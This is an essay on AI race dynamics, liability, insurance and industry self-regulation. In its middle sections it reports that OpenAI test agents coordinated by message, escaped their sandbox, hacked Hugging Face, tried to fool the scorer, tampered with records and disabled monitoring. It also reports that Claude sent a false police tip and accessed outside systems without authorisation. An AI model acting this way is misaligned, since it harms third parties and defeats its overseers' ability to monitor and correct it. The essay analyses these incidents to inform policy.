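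Competition can also make companies too slow. If models share faults and testing is unreliable, the cheapest way to find out whether a model is safe is to let a rival release one and watch. If both companies wait, neither releases a model, even when they would jointly profit from a release. If the chance of a fault is higher still, no company releases a model before testing it. This gives some support to the idea that danger itself restrains companies. But Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe model before it does further harm, which a company that had lost control of its model might not be able to do.

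### How the number of companies matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that having more competitors makes this race more dangerous, although competition usually benefits customers. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as more companies join. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

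Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a different result. In that model, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional competitors make everyone less reckless. Since Polborn worked on both models, the disagreement presumably comes from their assumptions, and it is a reason not to treat having fewer companies as an obvious remedy. But in both models a race can occur with only two companies, and there are already more than two.

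Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated the length and risk of a race among three companies. They start with AI that can automate the engineering of AI models and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set one pace for all three in their joint interest, it would take 69 months and carry a 6% risk. The risk is 53% with two companies racing and 81% with four.

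These figures don't measure how dangerous the real race is, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one company adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down somewhat and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves.

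Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that rivals slow down when one company credibly commits to going slower. But in Gan's model, a small slowdown by one company makes the others speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what every surviving company keeps.

Extra safety work has a similar limit. If all three companies in Gan's model put 25% of their computing power into safety instead of 5%, they would race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves speed to each company, not to slow the race, though its audits could still make the race safer.

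### When two profit-seeking companies pace themselves

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If both men meant what they said, their companies differ from the two in the table, each of which would release early even if it were certain the other would wait.

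Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any government making them. At every moment each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability *A* is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Nothing can go wrong while the more advanced firm is at or below this threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at a hazard rate λ, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm *i* with rival *j* earns profits at the rate

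exp(α*Aᵢ* − β*Aⱼ*)

Here α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

If the firms race, they go at full speed forever. If they pace themselves, they both stay at the threshold and advance with it. In the simplest version, λ is the same at any distance above the threshold. Racing then makes both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) a year, in return for a yearly hazard of λ. Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when

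λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.10 a year, or roughly a one in ten chance of disaster every year.

This comparison is between the two firms' joint choices, but each firm decides alone. The paper therefore looks for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. Pacing is an equilibrium at or above the same cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), because a firm that breaks away can expect its rival to start racing too. Racing is an equilibrium up to a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, because a firm whose rival will race regardless gets nothing in return for slowing down and loses the full effect of its own progress.

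Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, so the second cutoff is 0.25 a year. If the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, the outcomes, in years of current profit, are as follows:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What is an equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5.0 | Pacing only |

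In the middle row, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but they may race because each expects the other to. Persuading each firm that the other will slow down could be enough to prevent the race. This range also best fits what Hassabis and Amodei said.

The top row is more worrying because both firms prefer to race, so no promise or treaty between them would help. At a hazard of 0.09, just under the first cutoff, racing is still more profitable despite a 59% chance of disaster within ten years. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of AI going really badly. Spread over ten years, that is a hazard of about 0.03, far too low to make these firms slow down for the sake of profit. They count only their own losses, and a firm can lose no more than everything it has.

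The cutoffs depend heavily on the assumed numbers. If capability raised profits twice as fast, both cutoffs would double, so a booming market makes restraint harder. If safety research kept up better, with *g* at 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.05. Nobody has measured *g* or knows where the threshold is. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would slow down more readily if they cared about the harm to everyone else, as many of their staff probably do.

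The firms also have to start pacing early enough, because during a pause a model above the threshold stays dangerous and profits stop growing. At a hazard of 0.15, a joint pause is better for the firms than racing only if safety research can catch up within about a year. When one firm is ahead, pacing also requires the leader to let the other catch up, which it may refuse to do if safety is too far behind.

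### What rivals can see

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A company that secretly starts racing can therefore build up a lead before anyone responds, and a longer delay makes secret racing more tempting.

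In the numerical example, pacing fails whatever the delay when the hazard is below 0.10, and can hold whatever the delay when the hazard is 0.25 or higher. Between those values, the length of the delay can determine whether pacing holds. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing can survive a delay of up to 22 months, but at 0.11 it breaks down if the delay is longer than four months. Evaluators who work inside the companies, such as those from METR, could shorten the delay by reporting progress before release. The model probably understates how useful this would be, because it treats an AI system as harmless until the company deploys it, whereas the Hugging Face incident began in a closed environment.

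Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the opposite, that teams cut safety more when they know one another's skill. The two results are compatible because knowing a rival's skill can have a different effect from knowing its actions. In the older model, each team decides once, and learning that a rival is close behind gives the leader a reason to take more risk. In the newer model, firms keep adjusting, so each can see the other slow down and respond, which makes an agreement easier to keep.

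Whether competitors slow down depends on trust as well as information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can't restart once they stop, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. With a great deal of trust, they almost never race forever. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm that would quickly learn if its rival stopped is tempted to wait instead of stopping first.

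A company's reputation affects its rivals as well as its customers. If it has a record of keeping its promises, rivals can trust it more easily and are then more likely to slow down. The leading companies' retreat from their pledges to pause must have made that trust harder to build.

### Where a penalty would change the outcome

None of these models includes a scandal, and most leave out government sanctions, but both are easy to add. If someone in the first table has to pay a $250 million penalty, the effect depends on who pays.

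| Who pays | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every company that releases early | A fine for skipping required tests | Each company tests, whatever its rival does |
| Only a company that releases early while its rival tests | A scandal over being worse than the competition | Each company tests if it thinks its rival is more than 73% likely to |
| Both companies, if either releases early | A new tax on the whole industry after an accident | Each company tests if it thinks its rival is more than 73% likely to |
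| Both companies, whatever they do | A general public dislike of AI | Both still release early |

A penalty can fall on other companies as well as the offender, but it has to depend on what the offender does. The last penalty does not, so it has no effect. Fining every offender works best because neither company then needs to trust the other.

Reputation probably works more like the second row. Journalists, recruits and customers compare AI companies with one another, so a company that cuts its testing when everyone else does is unlikely to stand out. Reputation can therefore help careful companies stay that way, but it does much less to stop a race that has already begun.

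The third row describes a regulatory threat aimed at the whole industry. This threat gets weaker as the number of companies grows. With five companies, each would have to believe that the other four would all test. If their decisions were independent, each of the four would have to be over 92% likely to test.

The model of pacing leads to a similar conclusion. In the case with a hazard of 0.05 a year, the two firms prefer to race. If governments would also shut down the whole industry at some yearly rate while any firm was above the safety threshold, that rate would add to the hazard, because a shutdown would also end both firms' profits. A shutdown rate of 0.05 would be enough to make pacing possible, but ruling out racing would take a rate above 0.20.

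Even then, a shared penalty restrains mainly the leader. The most advanced firm determines the danger, so a follower that slows down loses customers without making a shutdown any less likely. A penalty on each firm's own conduct would affect followers too. But it would make slowing down worthwhile regardless of what the rival did only if it cut the offender's profit growth by more than 25 percentage points a year for as long as the offender stayed above the threshold, which is longer than most scandals last.

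In Gan's 75% case, getting there a month earlier than its rivals raises a company's chance of the prize enough to add about 2.5% to its expected value. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is roughly $25 billion for each month gained. Boeing lost about as much in market value over two days after the second 737 MAX crash, but to cancel the gain from rushing, an AI company would have to expect a loss that size for every month it saved. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49% if reputation took away half of the gain, and to 12% if it took away all of it.

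If the risk of a full-speed race is 25% instead, the same calculation gives about $3 billion a month. This figure is smaller because of how Gan fits the model. At 25% risk, a weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed. Both sums far exceed the $1 million fines in the state laws, though being forced to withdraw its best models could cost a company as much as the smaller sum.

### Investors

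These models can represent the influence of investors as impatience, as a bigger prize for winning, or as a threat to stop funding a company that falls behind. Impatience seems the least important. In Gan's main case, a racing company will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the hazard by 8.3 percentage points, and only 0.25 of those points come from the cost of waiting for profits. The threat to funding could matter more. A developer that must keep raising money may not survive a slow year, which would push the $180 million for testing alone in the first table towards zero.

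The clearest example of investors' influence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran a nonprofit and owed no duty to maximise investors' profits. But Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and other investors pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom had been expecting to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. This shows how hard it would be for a board to impose a costly decision that investors and staff both rejected, but not that investors opposed caution, since the dispute was not clearly about safety.

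Investors have also attached conditions to their funding. When the Japanese company SoftBank led a funding round for OpenAI in 2025, it could reduce its contribution if OpenAI did not reorganise its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI did so in October. The reorganisation made the company easier to invest in, but there is no direct evidence that it led to less testing.

Competition for users can have the same effect even when no investor asks for it. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources from planned products to improving ChatGPT. AI stocks fell when the companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. The fall may have had other causes, but leaders about to sell shares to the public will have noticed it.

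Some investors have a reason to want the opposite. Nvidia and Microsoft have both invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor with stakes in both companies gains little when one takes customers from the other, and loses on both if a catastrophe destroys the industry, so it should prefer something closer to Gan's common rule. There is little sign that Nvidia or Microsoft has pushed for this, perhaps because Nvidia sells the companies chips and Microsoft sells them computing power, so both profit from the race.

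### China

People who argue that American companies shouldn't slow down most often cite China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the country with the most advanced AI would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to stay ahead. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In game-theoretic terms, China adds players that American law can't bind and American companies find hard to trust.

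In *The Suicide Region*, Tan examines why the United States and China are both speeding up AI development while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Economic theory normally predicts that investors will wait when an investment is very uncertain. Tan argues that each country is racing to pre-empt the other because the danger of coming second outweighs the value of waiting.

Whether racing is rational depends on how bad it is to come second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or accept a moratorium, and assumes that if a racing country wins, it avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. Suppose the countries are level, and racing alone would raise one's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Racing alone is still a mistake if the loser of a safe race gets more than about 61% as much as the winner. If the loser gets nothing, racing is clearly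 better for the country that does it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how valuable winning would be. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that advocates of racing overestimate what a country would gain by winning, underestimate the risks and overlook the alternatives. Winning would be worth very little to a country that could not control what it had built. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also disputes the argument that "if we don't build it, they will". But a model that assumes the loser does fairly well won't reassure a government that believes Aschenbrenner.

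The US government has not always treated its lead over China in AI as decisive. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips, which were well ahead of China's own, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that this would keep China dependent on American technology, but a government that thought everything depended on staying ahead would probably not have let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up.

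It is also unclear how Chinese developers would react to an American slowdown. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. If so, Chinese developers may already be working about as fast as they can, and an American slowdown would narrow the gap without making them faster. It might slow them a little if they learn from American models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of training on ChatGPT's output.

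The companies would have strong reasons to race even without China. Gan's three companies choose full speed even though they face no foreign rival, and OpenAI's "code red" was a response to Google. China matters more for how long a slowdown can last. With a lead of several months, American companies could delay a model by a few weeks without falling behind. But they would need China to slow down too in order to stretch the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69, as Gan's common rule would.

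## Why loss of control is a hard case for penalties after the fact

Customers leave a company, and governments fine it, after something has gone wrong and people have found out. For a faulty car or a chatbot that flatters its users, this is often soon enough, because the victims can complain and the company is still around to compensate them and improve.

Loss of control is harder to deter with penalties after the fact. It may begin inside a company, before anyone has a product to judge. Most of the victims may be outsiders, and the studies of polluters and British financial firms suggest that companies lose little business for harming outsiders. The damage may exceed the value of everything the company owns. It may also be irreversible, leaving no chance to apply what was learned.

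### Harm larger than the company

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people and companies have too little reason to be careful when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause, since their victims would bear the rest. Lawyers call them judgment-proof, because a court can't take money they don't have.

Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, about two thirds of what the US economy produces in a year. Society's expected loss is 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion. A $50 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worth it for society, but a company that cared only about money would not take it.

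The table keeps the 1% chance and varies the harm.

| Harm | Society's expected loss | The company's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| $200 trillion | $2 trillion | $20 billion |

If courts make the company pay in full for the harm it causes, it has the right incentive to prevent harm up to $2 trillion and no further incentive beyond that. Reducing a $20 trillion disaster to a $4 trillion one would save society an expected $160 billion, but the company would gain nothing financially because either disaster would bankrupt it.

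Reputation can't fill this gap, because the $2 trillion already includes it. Most of a frontier company's value is the profit that investors expect it to earn from customers who trust it. Lost trust, fines and damages together can't cost the company more than $2 trillion.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes an opposing effect that makes precautions slightly cheaper for a company than they look. If the company went bankrupt, it would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. But at a 1% chance of disaster, this lowers the expected cost of a $50 billion precaution by at most $500 million.

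Ordinary accidents are unlikely to bankrupt the largest AI companies. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one of the most expensive industrial accidents ever, cost BP about $65 billion, far less than OpenAI or Anthropic is worth. Trout thinks judgment-proofness, the inability to pay the damages one owes, matters for companies with considerable assets only in large catastrophes. He stresses other distortions among AI developers: the race for market share, safety research that benefits rivals who didn't pay for it, the damage that one company's accident would do to the whole industry's reputation, and overconfidence.

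This is reassuring about accidents costing tens of billions of dollars, but Trout allows an exception for a severe loss of control. The most a company can actually pay is also less than its market value, because it can't pay victims with profits that investors no longer expect after the accident. Smaller developers reach their limit much sooner. Mistral, worth €11.7 billion in 2025, could not pay for an accident a hundredth as large as the one that would ruin the company in the example.

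### Insurance

Insurance could replace the risk of a rare, ruinous loss with a regular premium. If insurers charged more for dangerous practices, a company would save money by being careful long before any disaster. But a company won't volunteer to insure against losses it would escape by going bankrupt, so a law would have to require it to buy insurance.

This has worked in at least one industry. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which Trout cites, studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to use bankruptcy to avoid clean-up costs. Small producers pumped less and did less environmental damage. The largest producers barely changed, since they could already pay for their accidents.

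Insurance can also make a company more careless, because the insurer will pay for its losses. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers do enough to counter this, for example by inspecting the company, making it bear part of each loss and refusing to cover reckless conduct. He proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures, so that each would have money at stake in the others' safety. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is in the AI insurance business but did not fund the research.

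No insurer could cover $20 trillion. All the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion in capital, so the insurer would be judgment-proof too. For a company worth $2 trillion, insurance would add little to the money at stake, but the insurer could inspect the company and would lose money if it overlooked a danger.

### Executives would suffer too

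Shavell's argument rests on a company's financial incentives alone, but a $20 trillion disaster would probably also harm the people who run the company and their families. A chief executive who fears for his life can spend the shareholders' money to protect it, so he might well approve the $50 billion precaution even though it would not make financial sense for the company.

This is a good reply to the example, where only one company can cause the disaster. It is weaker in a race because, as Dziuda argued, an executive who expects a rival to cause a catastrophe gains little safety by slowing down.

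Executives also have to believe in the danger before they will make sacrifices to avoid it. People who think the danger is small are more likely to start AI companies and to push ahead when others hesitate, so the fear of dying in a catastrophe has the least effect on the companies that most need restraint.

### Small accidents as warnings

A more promising reply is that penalties can come before the catastrophe. If careless companies have small accidents before large ones, the penalties for the small ones may be enough to make them careful in time.

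Suppose the company's carelessness also creates a 50% chance of a minor accident, and the same $50 billion precaution would prevent both the accident and the catastrophe. The company already expects to lose $20 billion from the catastrophe, so it will take the precaution if the minor accident adds at least $30 billion to its expected losses. At a 50% chance, that means an accident that would cost the company at least $60 billion.

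That is only 3% of the company's value. British financial firms lost nearly as large a share of their value when they wronged customers or investors, but not when they harmed strangers. If the chance of a minor accident is 10%, the accident has to cost the company $300 billion, or 15% of its value. Warnings therefore work best when small accidents are common and expensive, and people notice them. They also work only if the company fixes the cause before its models become much more capable.

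### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its public products, in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. The main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Some of the problems in the test may have been impossible. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and 700 that went on to join the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

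METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said they were seeking the answers. The agents also put a lot of effort into tampering with records of their actions. None of this raised their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade. Some agents refused to take part, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes, but many others carried on.

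| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation, repairs the affected system and later resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, makes it public |
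| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the activity before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but according to its later timeline, the alert came three days after Hugging Face made the incident public. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and a school or a small hospital might not have noticed anything.

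OpenAI disclosed its involvement in the attack the day after it found the evidence, although California's incident-reporting law did not require it to. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented the attack. It used software to monitor models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later found that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, it had reason to turn off the filters that make them refuse, but that didn't justify leaving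 them unmonitored. OpenAI had put its strongest protections on its customer products, as one would expect if it was mainly protecting its reputation with customers.

Seven months earlier, Trout had given a very similar example of a catastrophic accident, in which a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. But he counts an accident as catastrophic only if it does at least $100 million of damage, and the Hugging Face incident did little economic harm.

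### What it cost OpenAI

OpenAI locked the research model away, moved staff to safety work and delayed training. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company reported "significant cost and delays" but gave no figure. Gan's model implies that a month is worth between $3 billion and $25 billion to a company worth $1 trillion, depending on the assumed risk, so the delay was probably the largest cost so far. But OpenAI chose to delay, and its reasons may have had little to do with outside pressure.

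The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. Alabama then issued a subpoena, and senators of both parties later sent questions. On 16 November California sued, asking a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal category that does not require the victims to be customers.

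California also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty for 80 would be $200,000 per defendant. If it instead counted each misled customer, and there were ten million, the penalty would be $25 billion. Courts have wide discretion over how to count violations, so the size of the penalty is hard to predict.

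Any penalty from investors is hard to see. In June, eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that a share sale could value OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion, and by September the company was seeking a higher valuation. But AI companies' values were rising generally, and OpenAI had no public share price that would show a fall. A loss of $60 billion, enough to change the decision in the example, could therefore have gone unnoticed.

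In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. In the example, the minor accident would have to cost the company $360 billion for the company to take full account of society's $200 billion expected loss. American law is far from allowing this, because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which is small for a minor accident.

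### The false police tip

A much less serious incident at Anthropic took far longer to become public. On 18 July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a case, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

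The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, describes other cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, and rates their impact as minimal.

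That is probably fair, but relying on small accidents is a problem because the less harm an accident does, the less likely its victims are to notice it, and the more its discovery depends on the company responsible. Hugging Face could hardly have missed an intrusion of more than 17,000 automated actions, but the Philadelphia police received a single piece of spam, which is easy to overlook.

A company may also search for accidents and miss them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search overlooked a set of records that included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it only in August, about seven months later, because it was collecting records to share with METR, an outside organisation (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity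 incidents*, 2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

### Whether the warning came in time

The Hugging Face incident did change behaviour. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", required monitoring whenever its more capable models have access to tools in training or tests, and wrote clearer rules about who can stop an experiment. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. People who argue that accidents can serve as warnings can fairly point out that these responses followed one in which nobody was hurt.

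But there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI had seen early signs in May. Before the attack became public, METR had also documented dozens of cases, across all the major companies, of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. These warnings did not prevent the attack, perhaps because they did the companies almost no harm. The attack did not end such problems either. In early October, Boone reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

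Courts may also act too slowly. Amodei feared in September that within six to twelve months a swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California took almost four months to file its lawsuit, and a trial could easily take more than a year. If Amodei is right about the pace, a court may still be hearing that case when the larger accident happens.

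Agents that are bad at hiding also cause a disproportionate share of small accidents. The agents at OpenAI tried to conceal what they were doing, but earlier in July they had sent so much traffic through one of the company's systems that it stopped working. More capable agents might avoid such mistakes. A year without incidents could then mean either that companies had fixed the problem or that their models had learned to avoid detection, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

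Irreversibility matters most for loss of control. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX until Boeing had fixed it, but nobody could ground an AI system that people could no longer stop. The warning argument therefore holds only if at least one visible accident happens after models become dangerous enough to frighten people and before they become too capable to stop. The Hugging Face incident may have been that accident, but another is not guaranteed.

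### What outsiders need to see

Customers, recruits and investors can punish a careless company only if they can tell it from a careful one. The figure of more than 80 losses of control means little to them unless they know how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious each loss was and how its rivals did. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such failures. Other developers may have had failures that they didn't disclose.

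If companies that admit accidents suffer for it while quiet ones don't, the penalty does more to discourage disclosure than to prevent accidents. OpenAI complained that California had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI company had identified. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but METR's earlier findings give the claim some support. California would answer that it sued partly because OpenAI was not open enough, as its complaint alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

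Governments can use information that never becomes public, but they need it before a model is released, and sometimes when there will be no release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should examine how a whole company works, including how it uses models internally, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They say it is not enough for companies to publish more, because many details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret.

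The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which matches today's best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit that thorough. The paper also warns that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks.

Embedded evaluators would help with this because they stay at the company. Amodei proposes giving outside experts lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check a company's promises, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Anthropic has already committed to this. Such evaluators could inform the public and also show rivals progress that would otherwise stay hidden.

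The investigation by METR and Redwood shows why lasting access matters. OpenAI asked them to study the events of 7 to 13 July and gave them about 1,300 records from agents, including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI was unusually open, but the signs in May fell outside those dates. According to CyberScoop, Senator Josh Hawley complained that the investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in late May might have seen what OpenAI's own team saw and told someone with the power to stop the tests.

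That would still depend on the company, which can restrict what evaluators see and, if it admitted them voluntarily, ask them to leave. The companies most willing to admit evaluators are also likely to need them least. The legal requirement that Amodei wants would solve much of this.

Incident reports cover more companies at a lower cost. METR has proposed that developers keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against instructions, and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Reports that included near misses would let people compare companies and see whether the same fault recurs. But a company can report only what it has noticed. On 12 July, for example, OpenAI could not have reported that its agents were inside another company's servers, because it did not yet know.

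Whistleblowers matter most when a company knows about a danger and keeps it from evaluators and officials. Laws such as California's protect some whistleblowers from retaliation, mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company may have less protection, and could also lose shares worth millions of dollars. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. Even good protection helps only when employees understand what they have seen. In late May, nobody seems to have realised yet how serious the agents' messages were, so the people at OpenAI who noticed them may have had no reason to blow the whistle.

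## What happened when other industries policed themselves

When outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one, they may punish both for the careless one's accident. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 study of the American chemical industry, Barnett and King compare an industry's shared reputation to common land, because every company benefits from it and any one of them can spoil it for the rest.

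Governments add to the problem, because it is easier for them to write one rule for a whole industry. When US officials could not work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, they charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. Investors seem to expect companies to suffer for their rivals' failures. Jarrell and Peltzman found in 1985 that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company that had made them.

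Companies that share a reputation would all gain from common safety standards, but each would gain even more by leaving the work to the others. Suppose an industry has ten equal companies. For $200 million a year, each can take precautions that spare the industry $500 million in expected losses, spread evenly across the ten. If all ten take them, each pays $200 million and saves $500 million. But a company that skips its precautions keeps the $200 million and gives up only $50 million in savings. Unless somebody checks, all ten have the same reason to skip. In an industry of two companies, each would bear half the losses from its own carelessness, or $250 million, and would take the precautions out of self-interest.

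An industry can also repair its reputation without becoming any safer. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) contrasts this with a fishery, which a village can save only by catching fewer fish. A trade association can instead try to improve public opinion of its members without changing their conduct.

### Responsible Care

On 3 December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The leak also damaged the reputations of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish between individual companies and the industry.

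In October 1989 the main US chemical trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which Canadian companies had started four years earlier, and required every member to take part. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, from planning for emergencies to supervising distributors. The codes specified which systems companies had to set up, but not what those systems had to achieve. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing its waste by using less paper in its offices.

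Enforcement was gentle, and one association board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, and that until 1996 only a hired consultant knew how individual companies were doing. The association expelled no companies, although some reportedly resigned when it pressed them to do more.

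King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, all of which had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and tracked how each company's emissions compared with that level over time.

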